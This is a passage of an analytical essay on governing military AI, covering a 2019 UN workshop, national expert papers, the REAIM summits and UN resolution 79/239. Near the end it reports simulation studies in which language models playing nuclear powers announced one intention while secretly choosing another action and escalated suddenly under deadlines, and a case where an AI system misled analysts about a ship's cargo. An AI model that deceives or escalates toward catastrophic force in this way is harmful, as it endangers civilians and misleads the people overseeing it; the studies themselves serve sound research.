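Sisson devotes a separate section to the benefits of military AI, which is unusual in a UN disarmament publication. AI could take over work that is "dull, dirty, and dangerous", reduce the cost of logistics and collect data in places that people cannot reach. Participants thought it had already greatly improved intelligence and surveillance by giving commanders more information and making it more accurate. They thought this information could also help maintain equipment and reduce harm to civilians. Sisson also suggests that AI could help peacekeeping by making clearer what armed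 forces can do and what they intend.

Better information can help armies spare civilians, but it does not guarantee that fewer will die. Suppose an army strikes ten targets a week and kills two bystanders each time, or 20 a week. If AI surveillance halves the deaths per strike but also finds enough targets for 50 strikes a week, the weekly toll rises to 50. Whether the technology reduces harm depends on how commanders use the time and targets it gives them. Sisson does not pursue this point in the summary.

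Participants agreed that governments and companies would have to work closely to obtain the benefits safely. They suggested industry standards for programming, common test protocols, and government openness about new AI capabilities. They also wanted companies to take part in the committees that review new weapons. An engineer who built a targeting program can explain its training data to military lawyers who might not know what to ask. But the engineer's employer may be selling the program, so the committee would need someone independent to check the answers.

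Two further recommendations were that industry, governments and diplomats should develop common terms and that everyone involved should receive training. Technical specialists needed to understand international relations and how governments make policy, while officials and officers needed to know how AI works and where it fails.

### How to govern it

Sisson's account of governance begins with uncertainty about how armed forces will use AI, whether existing law covers the problems, and where states should discuss them. Rapid technical change and the lack of agreed definitions made all of this worse. Some participants doubted that current law could govern every military use of AI. They thought humanitarian law might not suit some features of the technology, but Sisson does not name them. This makes the claim hard to assess, because the law on attacks already applies to an AI-assisted strike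 but is much less applicable to a program that leads a president to rush a decision.

The participants generally agreed that no single remedy would be enough, and they expected to need self-regulation by companies, transparency and confidence-building measures between states, and intergovernmental agreements. The argument for combining them is that each reaches people the others miss. A company can stop its engineers from releasing an untested model but cannot reassure a rival military, and a treaty between governments may come too late to affect how the engineers designed the model. The conclusion is weak because almost anyone could accept it. Governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted to avoid one could both agree that "many governance approaches" were necessary, and Sisson does not suggest an order of priority.

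Participants agreed that the UN system offered "useful platforms" for discussion, but they did not choose between the CCW, the First Committee and a new body.

The workshop therefore framed the issue quite differently from the campaigners. Its title used the critical word "militarisation", but Sisson otherwise writes of "military applications", which sounds neutral and leaves room for benefits. The workshop treated autonomous weapons as one risk among several, and its chief concerns were hidden errors, haste and rivalry between states. It looked to the UN in general as the forum and to a mixture of mostly voluntary measures as the remedy.

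The individual ideas behind this emphasis predated the workshop. UN experts had foreseen automated decision aids in 1990, UNIDIR had written about accidents, and both Guterres and Nakamitsu had looked beyond weapons in 2018. The workshop was a dedicated meeting on these concerns, held under UN auspices and attended by companies. All participants agreed that, outside the debate on LAWS, discussion of military AI was "underdeveloped".

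The summary is weak evidence of what governments thought. Participants did not negotiate a text, and Sisson does not attribute any view to a named person, country or company. When she writes that "some, though not all" doubted the law, a reader cannot tell whether the doubters were diplomats, academics or employees of a software firm. Anonymity may have helped make the discussion "candid", as she calls it, but it also meant that nobody could later hold a government to what its expert had said. The summary also never mentions human rights, and it presents better surveillance as a benefit without considering the people being watched. Philip Alston and Christof Heyns, whose human rights reports had helped start the UN debate, would probably have noticed this omission.

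### Teaching the engineers

UNODA went furthest in educating technologists. It first ran small pilot projects with science and engineering students. In 2022 it worked with SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, on activities that included a week of online workshops for AI postgraduates, according to InDepthNews' *UN takes to new ways to promote nuclear disarmament*. The partners saw responsible innovation as an "upstream" contribution to disarmament, meaning that engineers would deal with dangers before diplomats had to.

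The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on Union support for the implementation of a project* (2022) then funded a larger programme, giving UNODA and SIPRI about €1.8 million for three years of work. Its preamble quotes Guterres's remarks at a 2019 AI summit but does not mention the New York workshop. Guterres's 2018 agenda is the more obvious precursor, since he had already called for responsible innovation there.

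The programme also addressed a different danger from the one that had most worried the workshop. It covered civilian AI that "irresponsible actors" might divert or misuse, and did not deal with how armies should use AI. The Council of the European Union's project plan, *Promoting Responsible Innovation in AI for Peace and Security* (2022), gives as examples deepfakes in disinformation campaigns and the recreational drones that the Islamic State group armed in Syria. The plan dates from October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so the later boom in generative AI does not explain this focus. Politics may partly explain it, because the Council specified that the project should not create new standards or enter areas reserved for states, and teaching students about misuse by terrorists is politically easier than telling governments how to run their armed forces.

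UNODA and SIPRI planned courses for students and educators, meetings with industry, and teaching materials. UNODA's *AI experts from around the world connect for a multi-stakeholder dialogue* records that the first student workshop took place on 16 and 17 November 2023. By the end, the partners had held five workshops for graduate students, six private meetings with companies, seven discussions among experts from different fields, two public panels and four meetings with university teachers. This closely matched the plan, but whether any engineer worked differently afterwards can't be judged from the number of events.

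The slides for these courses, UNODA's *Responsible AI for Peace and Security* (2025), offer something like the common vocabulary sought at the workshop. They divide risks into misuse; accidents, in which the intended use of a system has unintended results; and "structural" risks, in which a technology changes the wider environment for the worse. Both military and civilian adoption of AI can affect peace. Students learn to assess a project by mapping what could go wrong, deciding whether the risk is tolerable, and working out what they can do themselves and what they should pass on to others.

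For example, a student might be building software that lets delivery drones navigate without satellite signals. An armed group could use it to fly explosives through jamming. The student could accept the risk, reduce it, abandon the project or transfer the problem to someone with more authority. To reduce the risk, the student might use a "diffusion fix", such as publishing the scientific results but giving the working software only to known customers. The student might also ask the university whether export controls apply.

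The slides define risk as likelihood multiplied by impact. If there is one chance in 1,000 each year that a group will use the software in an attack that kills 20 people, the expected toll is 0.02 deaths a year. If restricting access halved the chance, it would also halve the expected toll. But a yearly chance of one in a million of an attack that kills 20,000 people gives the same 0.02, and a disarmament official would surely worry about it more. The student cannot know either probability with much confidence, so the result is not a measurement. The formula is useful mainly because it makes people consider both likelihood and impact.

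A shared classroom vocabulary is also less than the workshop had asked for, because governments and companies have not agreed to use it. *AI risks for international peace and security*, published by the Indian think tank ORF, points out that companies' definitions disproportionately influence how people discuss the risks of AI. Diplomats who adopt the industry's terms may also adopt its priorities.

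UNODA published the programme's main teaching text on 31 July 2025 as number 45 in its Occasional Papers, the series that had included its volume on autonomous weapons eight years earlier. In the *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer (2025) explain how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the chance that someone will misuse it. Teachers can use the material in their courses, and individuals can study it on their own. Announcing the handbook in *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), UNODA acknowledged that AI practitioners find it hard to foresee the harm their work might do, but considered them well placed to prevent it.

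Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) acknowledged the limits of this approach in the programme's final report that November, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. They found that the companies with the most advanced models routinely took measures against misuse, but were inconsistent and not always open about their methods. Smaller firms commonly told them that misuse was rarely a top priority and that they felt poorly equipped to handle it. Universities still taught little about responsible AI, and most civil society guidance was in English.

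The final report concluded that self-governance would not be enough and that governments had to set minimum standards together. A company that pays to test and restrict its models may face a competitor that releases a similar model without doing either. The course slides had recommended responsible innovation partly because it "facilitates by-passing geopolitical deadlock", but the report's solution depended on governments, whose existing forums did not fit the problem well. The CCW and the international summits on military AI concentrated on military development, and the negotiators of the UN's Global Digital Compact had largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military uses were outside their remit.

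## The American, Russian and Chinese papers for the workshop

Melanie Sisson's summary of the New York workshop lists many risks of military AI but explains few of them. Fuller explanations appear in four papers that UNODA published with the summary. The organisers commissioned three from an American, a Russian and a Chinese author, and Jennifer Spindel, a political scientist at the University of New Hampshire, wrote the fourth, an introduction comparing them.

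None of the authors wrote as a government official. Paul Scharre, who had addressed CCW delegates in 2014, directed the technology programme at CNAS. Vadim Kozyulin worked at the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, and was a professor at the Academy of Military Science. The Chinese paper is credited only to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a non-governmental organisation in Beijing, but Spindel identifies its author as Wu Jinhuai. The papers are better evidence of how specialists in the three countries saw the subject than of what their governments would accept.

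### Definitions of AI

In *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre (2019) treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine. He defines the field as the study of making machines intelligent, and intelligence as the ability to find the best way to a goal in a wide range of environments. The systems of 2019 had only "narrow" intelligence, meaning they could do the particular tasks people had programmed or trained them to do. They could classify data, detect unusual behaviour, make predictions and make complicated operations run better.

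Wu defines AI as the research and development of methods and systems for "simulating, extending, and expanding human intelligence". (Spindel miscopies the first word as "stimulating".) Wu distinguishes narrow AI from artificial general intelligence, which would think and learn much as people do, and from a future superintelligence. But Wu also cites Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, who wanted diplomats to discuss only AI that already existed.

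Kozyulin does not define AI and asks experts to agree on what "military artificial intelligence" means. He considers it a way to improve known weapons through autonomy, better sensors and more reliable communications, rather than a new type of weapon. The Russian armed forces started using the term AI only around 2017. Before that they spoke of robotics, and the Defence Ministry's dictionary still defined a "combat robot" as a device with humanlike behaviour that does some or all of a person's work on a combat mission. Kozyulin therefore writes mostly about machines, whereas Scharre is more interested in software, which inspectors cannot count the way they count machines.

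### The comparison with electricity

Scharre concludes from his definition that there is "nothing intrinsically concerning" about militarising AI, a view that fits poorly with the workshop's title. He sees it as no more concerning than militarising computers or electricity. Armies use electricity both to light hospitals and to launch missiles, and nobody proposes a treaty on its military use. Scharre worries about particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and nuclear operations.

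Scharre's comparison of AI with industrial technology gives reason for concern. Industrial technology allowed governments to mobilise whole societies for war, and he blames the scale of killing in the two world wars on industrialisation as a whole, not on one or two inventions. He expects AI to change war in a similar way, mainly by speeding up how armed forces process information and command their units. If he is right, governments could find each use of AI acceptable and still end up with a more destructive kind of war, which a ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent.

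Electricity also differs from AI in how it fails. When the power goes off, everyone in the building notices, but a faulty image classifier keeps producing answers that look like correct ones. Several of the risks that Scharre describes depend on errors being hard to notice.

### Accidents and missing wartime data

Scharre calls the AI systems of 2019 "brittle", meaning they could work very well in familiar conditions and then fail suddenly in slightly different ones. A self-driving car that is usually safer than a human driver might steer into a parked car. He also mentions AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which reportedly played badly on a board of a different size, though his source is an answer on Quora.

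Engineers find such faults by testing. Waymo, the self-driving car company, had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads by 2018 and was simulating another 10 million miles every day. Armed forces have almost no equivalent, because wars are rare and nobody can test a system in the next one before it starts. They can hold exercises and run simulations, but these include only the situations that testers think of. Testers also have to allow for an enemy who is trying to make the system fail, a problem Waymo rarely faces.

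A small technical failure could have large political effects. Scharre describes a system that passed its peacetime tests but meets unfamiliar conditions in a crisis and kills some of the other side's troops. Its owners may regain control within minutes, but by then the public in the other country is angry and its leaders find it hard to back down.

Scharre recognises that automation can also prevent accidents, as autopilots have in commercial aviation. Soldiers, like machines, first enter battle without having experienced it, but he thinks they cope better because they can adapt their training to situations it didn't cover.

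### Predelegation and the Cuban Missile Crisis

An autonomous system that works perfectly can still cause a war its owners do not want. Leaders who use such systems give them authority in advance to act in a crisis, which is called "predelegating", so they have to predict what they will want when the crisis comes. People often predict this badly, a tendency psychologists call projection bias.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided that they would attack if the Soviets shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba. The Soviets did shoot one down, and the Americans changed their minds. An automated system carrying out the original decision would have attacked. (Spindel describes this as a decision about attacking the Soviet Union, but the plan was to strike anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba.)

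Predelegation has some merit. Leaders do not always make better decisions under pressure than they made beforehand, and a threat that they can easily withdraw may not deter anyone. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. This gives governments a reason to limit their own choices in advance, but they would then be unable to do what the Americans did in 1962.

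### Overtrust and the Patriot shootdowns

Letting AI only advise and leaving the decision to a person is an obvious precaution, but Scharre calls it "no panacea" because of automation bias. In one experiment, researchers filled a building with smoke to simulate a fire, and participants followed a robot the wrong way even after being told it was broken.

His military example is the Patriot, a highly automated American air defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft and killed both crew members. Days later, another Patriot missile killed the pilot of an American jet.

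Scharre writes that humans were in the loop in both shootdowns and failed to prevent them. Spindel writes that the Patriot that hit the British aircraft was in automated mode, which allows it to launch missiles without human intervention. The two accounts are compatible if the crew were supervising a system that would fire unless they stopped it, which the Advisory Board would have called "on the loop". Spindel also assigns the American jet to the Air Force, though it belonged to the Navy.

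The difference matters for preventing a repetition. If the crew approved a launch because they believed the computer, they needed better information or more time. If the system fired because nobody cancelled the launch, its designers could have required approval instead. Requiring approval would not help much, however, if the crew then approved whatever the system recommended.

### Racing in speed and safety

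Scharre thought the phrase "AI arms race", which journalists often used in 2019, was misleading. He argued that rivals in earlier arms races had spent ever larger sums on battleships or nuclear weapons, whereas companies were developing most AI and armed forces were adopting it from them. He was more concerned that governments would compete to act faster and to deploy systems sooner.

In a race for speed, each side takes people out of more decisions to react before the other does. Scharre compares this with the stock market, where algorithms trade in microseconds. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the US market lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. Two years later, a faulty algorithm at Knight Capital, a trading firm, began making mistaken trades at a rate of $2.6 million a second. After 45 minutes the firm had lost $460 million, more than its entire assets. Two rival military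 systems might likewise provoke each other into a "flash war" before anyone understood what was happening.

Financial regulators introduced circuit breakers, which suspend trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, rather than trying to prevent every crash. On one day in 2015, these tripped more than 1,200 times around the world. Scharre wants armed forces to build in their own, since no outside authority can pause a war. A navy could, for instance, program its drones to stop and wait for orders after ten engagements. But a stock exchange can halt all its traders together, while the navy would have to stop its own drones without knowing whether the enemy's would stop too. The market example therefore illustrates the danger better than it shows how to deal with it.

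Wu is more resigned to very fast wars. Wu writes that people have no choice but to rely on autonomous systems in cyberspace and electronic warfare, and that autonomous fighting "might be the only way out" once hypersonic missiles and drone swarms are common. Wu also maintains that human soldiers remain the ultimate decision makers and must be able to take over at any time. These positions are hard to reconcile, because soldiers can't take over if a battle ends before they notice it.

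The other race is a peacetime one over safety. Governments afraid of falling behind may skip tests, and all of them could end up with unreliable weapons, a fear the workshop's participants shared. Scharre observes that similar pressure may have contributed to accidents with airline autopilots and self-driving cars.

He also points out that armed forces have a strong interest in testing, since a weapon that fails or that the enemy can hack is of little use to them. That interest is probably weakest when a fault is hard to see. Unlike a gun that jams in training, a program that misidentifies vehicles only under wartime conditions may remain in service for years without anyone noticing the fault.

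### Submarines and early warning

Kozyulin mainly fears that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. He starts from a joint American-Soviet statement of 1990, under which a relationship is strategically stable if neither side has a serious opportunity or incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, even in a crisis. Hidden submarines help maintain this stability, because a government that destroyed its enemy's missiles on land would still expect retaliation from the sea.

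He thought that large fleets of unmanned vessels might eventually track submarines and make the oceans "more transparent". The US Navy already had a prototype, the Sea Hunter. AI might also guide precise, low-yield weapons to command posts, and American missile defences might stop some of the surviving Russian missiles. Russia would then be less sure that it could retaliate.

Spindel adds that such fears could be dangerous even if they were mistaken. A government that expects to lose its submarines may want to use its nuclear weapons while it still can, or it may put them on higher alert and give officers authority to launch them, which makes an accident more likely. This is a good argument about perceptions, but the actual threat to submarines is harder to assess from the papers. An attacker would need to find all of the submarines at nearly the same time, because a single survivor could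 destroy several cities. Neither Spindel nor Kozyulin estimates how close anyone was to being able to do this.

Kozyulin expected countries that fell behind in AI to look for other ways to threaten their rivals. His Russian example is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone that, by his account, can carry a warhead of up to 100 megatons to an enemy's coast. He also worried that engineers could hand threat assessment to machines through a series of technical changes, without governments ever making a political or military decision to do so.

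Spindel's claim that all three authors saw promise in using AI for nuclear early warning overstates their agreement. The published Chinese paper does not discuss nuclear early warning, and Kozyulin writes that using AI to assess and respond to threats would increase the risk of unintended war. Scharre argues that governments would have less reason to attempt a surprise attack if AI could reliably detect preparations for one. But he doubts that it could, because surprise attacks are so rare that nobody knows which signs to look for. In the 1980s the Soviet Union tried to predict an American nuclear attack with Operation RYaN, an intelligence programme that monitored, among other things, how much blood was in blood banks.

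The main example of a false alarm is from September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles heading for the country. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was malfunctioning, partly because five missiles seemed too few for the start of a nuclear war. Scharre fears that an officer with a more complex and opaque system might believe a false alarm.

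Spindel suggests that AI could also have done what Petrov did, by flagging the five missiles as anomalous. Faster analysis could give leaders more time, which is valuable when a missile may arrive in as little as eight minutes. Both benefits are plausible, but engineers would have to train the system without recordings of a real nuclear attack. Petrov also relied on an idea of how a sensible enemy would behave, which he could not have got from satellite data alone.

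### How far to believe an alarm

A hypothetical calculation, not taken from the four papers, shows why even a very accurate warning system could mislead its users. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. The system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days without an attack, or about once every 27 years.

Over 10 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. Of roughly 1,100 alarms in total, 100 would be real, so the probability that any one alarm is real is about 9 per cent:

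$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.00001\times0.999}{0.00001\times0.999+0.99999\times0.0001}\approx 0.09$$

An officer who knew only that the system was "99.9 per cent accurate" might assume that an alarm was probably real. Improving detection to 100 per cent would barely change the probability that an alarm was real, but reducing false alarms to 1 in 100,000 days would raise it to about 50 per cent.

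A second, independent system with the same error rates would help much more. If both gave an alarm on the same day, the probability of a real attack would be about 99.9 per cent, because two unrelated false alarms would hardly ever coincide. This assumes that the systems are independent. If engineers trained both on the same simulated attacks, or fed both sets of readings into one AI model, a single mistake might produce two alarms.

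The likelihood that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. In a severe crisis, the daily chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000, and about 91 per cent of the first system's alarms would be real. But nobody can measure the chance of an attack, so frightened leaders could be very confident in an alarm mainly because they already expected an attack.

### Three views of arms control

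The three authors support transparency and confidence-building measures, as the workshop's participants did. None proposes a general ban on military AI, but they disagree about how much more is possible beyond these measures.

Scharre thinks that arms control for AI as a whole would be as impractical as arms control for industrialisation. Anyone can read the research and download many of the models. But governments have banned landmines and cluster munitions without banning the underlying technology, and he thinks they might ban some uses of AI in the same way. Checking compliance would be difficult because inspectors cannot see software as they can see a warship. He places most hope in each country acting by itself to test its systems thoroughly and combine human and machine judgement in what he calls a "centaur" approach.

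This remedy fits poorly with his account of racing. If a government skips tests because it fears its rivals, advice to test more will not remove that fear. He needs the agreements between states more than he seems to admit.

Kozyulin insists more strongly that international regulation is necessary, though he agrees that nobody can stop the development of military AI. He proposes adapting the Vienna Document, an agreement under which European and North American states exchange information about their conventional forces. States would publish data on unmanned equipment on land, at sea and in the air, and give notice of some military activities and of demonstrations of new autonomous weapons. This is the most concrete proposal in the four papers, but it reflects his emphasis on machines. A state could truthfully report 500 remotely controlled drones one month, then make them all autonomous with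 a software update the next.

Wu is the most doubtful about arms control between the major powers and considers an "algorithm-control agreement" unlikely while their relations remain poor, but still regards a legal framework for military AI as urgent. Wu seems most concerned that armed forces are adopting the technology before anyone has settled the legal and ethical questions. Wu lists many of these questions, including how to define autonomous weapons, how to guarantee human judgement, and who should be held responsible for the damage. In that list, Wu cites UNIDIR's 2017 primer on definitions, which is direct evidence that the institute's work had reached a Chinese specialist.

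Wu asks whether humanitarian law will apply to AI weapons and whether the weapons themselves should be accountable for damage. These questions were less open than the paper suggests, because CCW delegates, including China's, had already addressed both in their draft guiding principles of August 2018. Wu answers few of the paper's questions, but prefers coordinating countries' ethical standards to adopting one uniform code. Wu recommends further discussion under UN leadership, with confidence-building measures and self-restraint in the meantime.

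These differences may partly reflect nationality, since Kozyulin dwells on American missile defence and Scharre relies on the good sense of well-run armed forces. But Kozyulin also criticises his own country, where he says arms manufacturers treat autonomy as a technical task and civil society pays little attention to human control.

### General-purpose models in military use

The most outdated part of the papers is their assumption that AI is narrow. Armed forces now use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can summarise reports, write software and suggest plans without separate training for each task. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks, partly to "augment warfighter decision-making". More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had used its general AI portal, GenAI.mil, according to The Straits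 Times' *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies* (2026). The portal offered Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok in August, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

Much of this use fits the comparison with electricity. During the war with Iran, specialists at the command that moves American troops and cargo built about 33 AI tools in two weeks, an official there said in an interview summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026). One tool took about 15 seconds to summarise a day's movements, a job that had taken four or five people hours to do.

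Narrow AI remains important too. The US Government Accountability Office examined ten American military and intelligence projects, of which automatic target recognition was the top priority, according to Report's *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026). In other projects, US Cyber Command was helping to develop a cyber operations system with an interface based on a large language model, and the Marine Corps was testing a network of AI agents to help units make decisions after losing contact with their commanders. Scharre's description of narrow systems therefore still applies to many weapons, but no longer to the systems used to advise commanders.

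General-purpose models are less likely to fail merely because a task is new, but they can still cause accidents, and their mistakes can be fluent and plausible. In its 2025 study of military AI, UNIDIR found that relevant data may still be scarce, incomplete or biased, and warned that a system approved for the desert may not work in snow. Armed forces that have used AI in recent wars have more experience to learn from than Scharre expected, but they may fight the next war somewhere else against a different enemy.

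The argument about predelegation has held up best, because it depends on leaders' inability to predict what they will want, not on any type of AI. Spindel thought an AI system would be unable to reconsider an order as humans do when circumstances change. A language model could in principle do this, but leaders would then be delegating that decision too, and would need to know how the model was likely to behave.

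Payne tested this by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. Full-scale nuclear attacks occurred, but rarely. Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. One that had seemed passive in open-ended games became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat and time was running out.

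In an earlier experiment, described in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five models tested were also prone to sudden escalation. These experiments were games played by older models with no lives at stake, so they do not show what a current model would do in command of an army. But they suggest that a government could see a model behave cautiously in many tests and still be surprised by it in a crisis with a deadline.

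Overtrust may have become a larger problem because a language model can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system combined secret intelligence with publicly available data. A mistaken boarding could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers, even though people were making the decisions.

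The race for speed differs somewhat from the one Scharre described. Language models can prepare decisions much faster than a staff can, though they do not react in microseconds. Major General Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of the US Army in Europe and Africa, said in December 2026 that targeting work that once took days and weeks now took minutes. *US Army Building “Autonomous Kill Webs” On Russia’s Doorstep* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that another general spoke of having to strike 1,500 targets a day in a war with Russia. If ten officers were on duty around the clock to approve these strikes, each would have less than ten minutes per target. UNIDIR still considers the faster "flash war" plausible, and more so with AI agents, which can carry out a series of actions by themselves.

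Evidence for a race to the bottom on safety is more mixed. UNIDIR warned in 2025 that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to adopt AI before testing it properly. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks* describes how the Pentagon pressed companies in early 2026 to provide their models on classified networks without the usual restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using the models for "all lawful purposes". That dispute was about who decides how to use a model, and it could have arisen even if the model had been well tested.

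The Pentagon then moved most of its classified work to other companies' models within months. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said relying on a single model had been a mistake. Using several models protects an armed force if one supplier falls behind or withdraws, and may prevent the same fault from affecting every system. But each replacement needs testing, and Michael said the leading company could change every month or even every week.

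## The summits and General Assembly resolutions on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The American, Russian and Chinese specialists who wrote for the 2019 workshop all wanted governments to discuss military AI. Governments began high-level talks in February 2023 at the summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands organised in The Hague, outside the UN. Diplomats have relied on the terms "responsible" and "the military domain" ever since. "The military domain" covers everything from logistics to weapons. "Responsible" implies that armed forces will use AI but leaves open how they should use it.

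### Three summits and a declaration

The Netherlands and South Korea led the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The second took place in Seoul in September 2024, and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. Companies, academics and civil society groups attended alongside governments. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, described the UN process as more formal than the summits but more inclusive of states.

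Each summit produced a text that governments could endorse without legal obligation. At The Hague, the United States also launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and relaunched it at the UN that November. *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024) gives the number of endorsements for the two 2023 texts as of 1 March 2024.

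| Text | Main requests to states | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Write national strategies for responsible use, follow international law, keep humans accountable | 57 by March 2024, including the United States and China |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Carry out ten measures on oversight, accountability and assurance | 54 by March 2024, including the United States but not China or Russia |
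| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Review weapons legally, test systems, keep humans appropriately involved | About 60, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña text, February 2026 | Assess risks in more detail, keep clear chains of command, test systems and train their users | 35, without the United States or China |

The Political Declaration is the most practical of the four. An army following it when buying software that ranks targets would have its lawyers review the software. A senior official would oversee the project because mistakes could be grave. The army would define exactly what the software is for, such as finding artillery in open country, and test it for that purpose throughout its service life. It would also check for unintended bias, keep records that its own specialists can audit, train officers to recognise automation bias, and make sure someone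 can switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

These measures are sound engineering practice and would probably prevent some accidents. But the declaration sets no minimum for the time or information an officer must have. An army could report that it had taken all ten measures and still give an operator 20 seconds to approve a strike on a house. The records also need only be open to a country's own defence staff. A rival has to trust that the tests were done, so the declaration does little to reduce the fear of falling behind that tempts governments to skip them.

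Support had fallen by the third summit. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported that only 35 of the 80 states present signed the A Coruña text, though another count gives 85 present. Comparisons with the earlier summits are rough, because governments could add their names to the Hague text afterwards. Of the two largest military powers, China endorsed only the first summit's text, while the United States endorsed the first two and led the declaration but did not endorse the 2026 text. The next summit is due in Nairobi in April 2027, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

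### UNODA's Occasional Paper No. 42

In December 2023, South Korea and UNODA also held a two-day conference in Geneva on governing military AI, with about 150 participants. It was the 22nd in a series of joint conferences on disarmament. The South Korean foreign ministry funded the paper that followed in June 2024, in the same Occasional Papers series as UNODA's earlier volume on autonomous weapons. Beyza Unal, who ran UNODA's unit for science, technology and international security, and Ulysse Richard, a consultant there, wrote it, but a disclaimer attributes the views to them alone.

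Unal and Richard's list of risks (malfunction, bias, opacity and escalation) was familiar from the 2019 workshop's proceedings. They are more original on the law and on what armed forces can learn from civilian AI. A legal review under Article 36 examines a weapon as it is at the time of the review. If the system continues to learn in service, its behaviour may change, so they recommend reassessing it throughout its life. They also suggest that governments require legal reviews in their contracts with suppliers, as a supplement to the state's own review.

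They draw on civilian industry, where AI has been unreliable at judging people, for instance in predicting who might be a criminal or deciding who should receive welfare, because human behaviour depends heavily on context and the data are limited. The warning surely applies even more strongly to software that uses a man's movements and telephone calls to infer that he is a fighter. They are undecided about openly released models, because outsiders can examine such a model and find its faults, but nobody can recall it once an armed group has a copy.

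Unal and Richard describe three broad routes for governance: the existing UN disarmament bodies, a new UN agency, and arrangements outside the UN. They see these as complementary, because relying on one would create "a single point of failure". Their first recommendation is a mechanism under the UN, where states that might be affected by military AI could take part as well as those that build it. They say a government could start one by proposing a new item in the First Committee, perhaps that same autumn, and would need only a majority. The resulting resolutions often collect states' views, request a report from the Secretary-General or set up a working group.

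The Netherlands and South Korea did almost exactly this a few months later. South Korea had paid for the paper and was already helping to lead the summits, so the paper may have described a plan that its diplomats already had in mind. It is better evidence that UNODA officials and the sponsors were thinking along the same lines by mid-2024 than that the paper influenced the two countries.

Unal and Richard were less certain about the purpose of UN talks. They asked whether states wanted common understandings, lower tensions, norms of responsible use or binding law, and said that all four could be complementary. That is true in principle, but a government that wants only common understandings may refuse to start talks if it suspects that others want binding law.

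### The first resolution and the words "other than"

More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the Dutch and South Korean draft. The South Korean delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors wanted to bring many countries into the dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The committee approved the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. North Korea and Russia voted against it. The full Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239, by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions.

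The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI at every stage from "pre-design" to decommissioning. It encourages states to assess the consequences for peace and to help developing countries with knowledge and good practice. It loosely defines "responsible" AI as including AI that is "human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy" and that armed forces use in compliance with international law. Under this definition a government cannot call an unlawful use responsible, but the definition otherwise adds little precision because the five adjectives are also general.

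Some of the resolution's language came from the summits. The voluntary Seoul text had called for measures relating to "human judgment and control over the use of force", and the resolution's preamble uses the same words. The resolution's sponsors had led both processes.

In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI "with specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The sponsors had a good diplomatic reason for this restriction, because the CCW's expert group was in the middle of a three-year mandate and many governments did not want a second set of talks to compete with it. In the preamble, the Assembly praised the group's work and called for "complementarity" between the two discussions.

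Because of the restriction, the General Assembly also had subjects to discuss that the CCW's mandate had left out, including software that recommends strikes for an officer to approve.

This division between the Assembly and the CCW suits the institutions better than the technology. On the usual reading, a software update that let a drone attack without an operator's approval would move it from the Assembly's subject to the CCW's, though the model, the training data and most of the possible errors would be the same. If both forums adopted standards, those standards could also differ on how much an officer must know before approving a machine's choice. Still, the words "specific focus" do not prohibit states from raising autonomous weapons, and several later did.

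### What states told the Secretary-General

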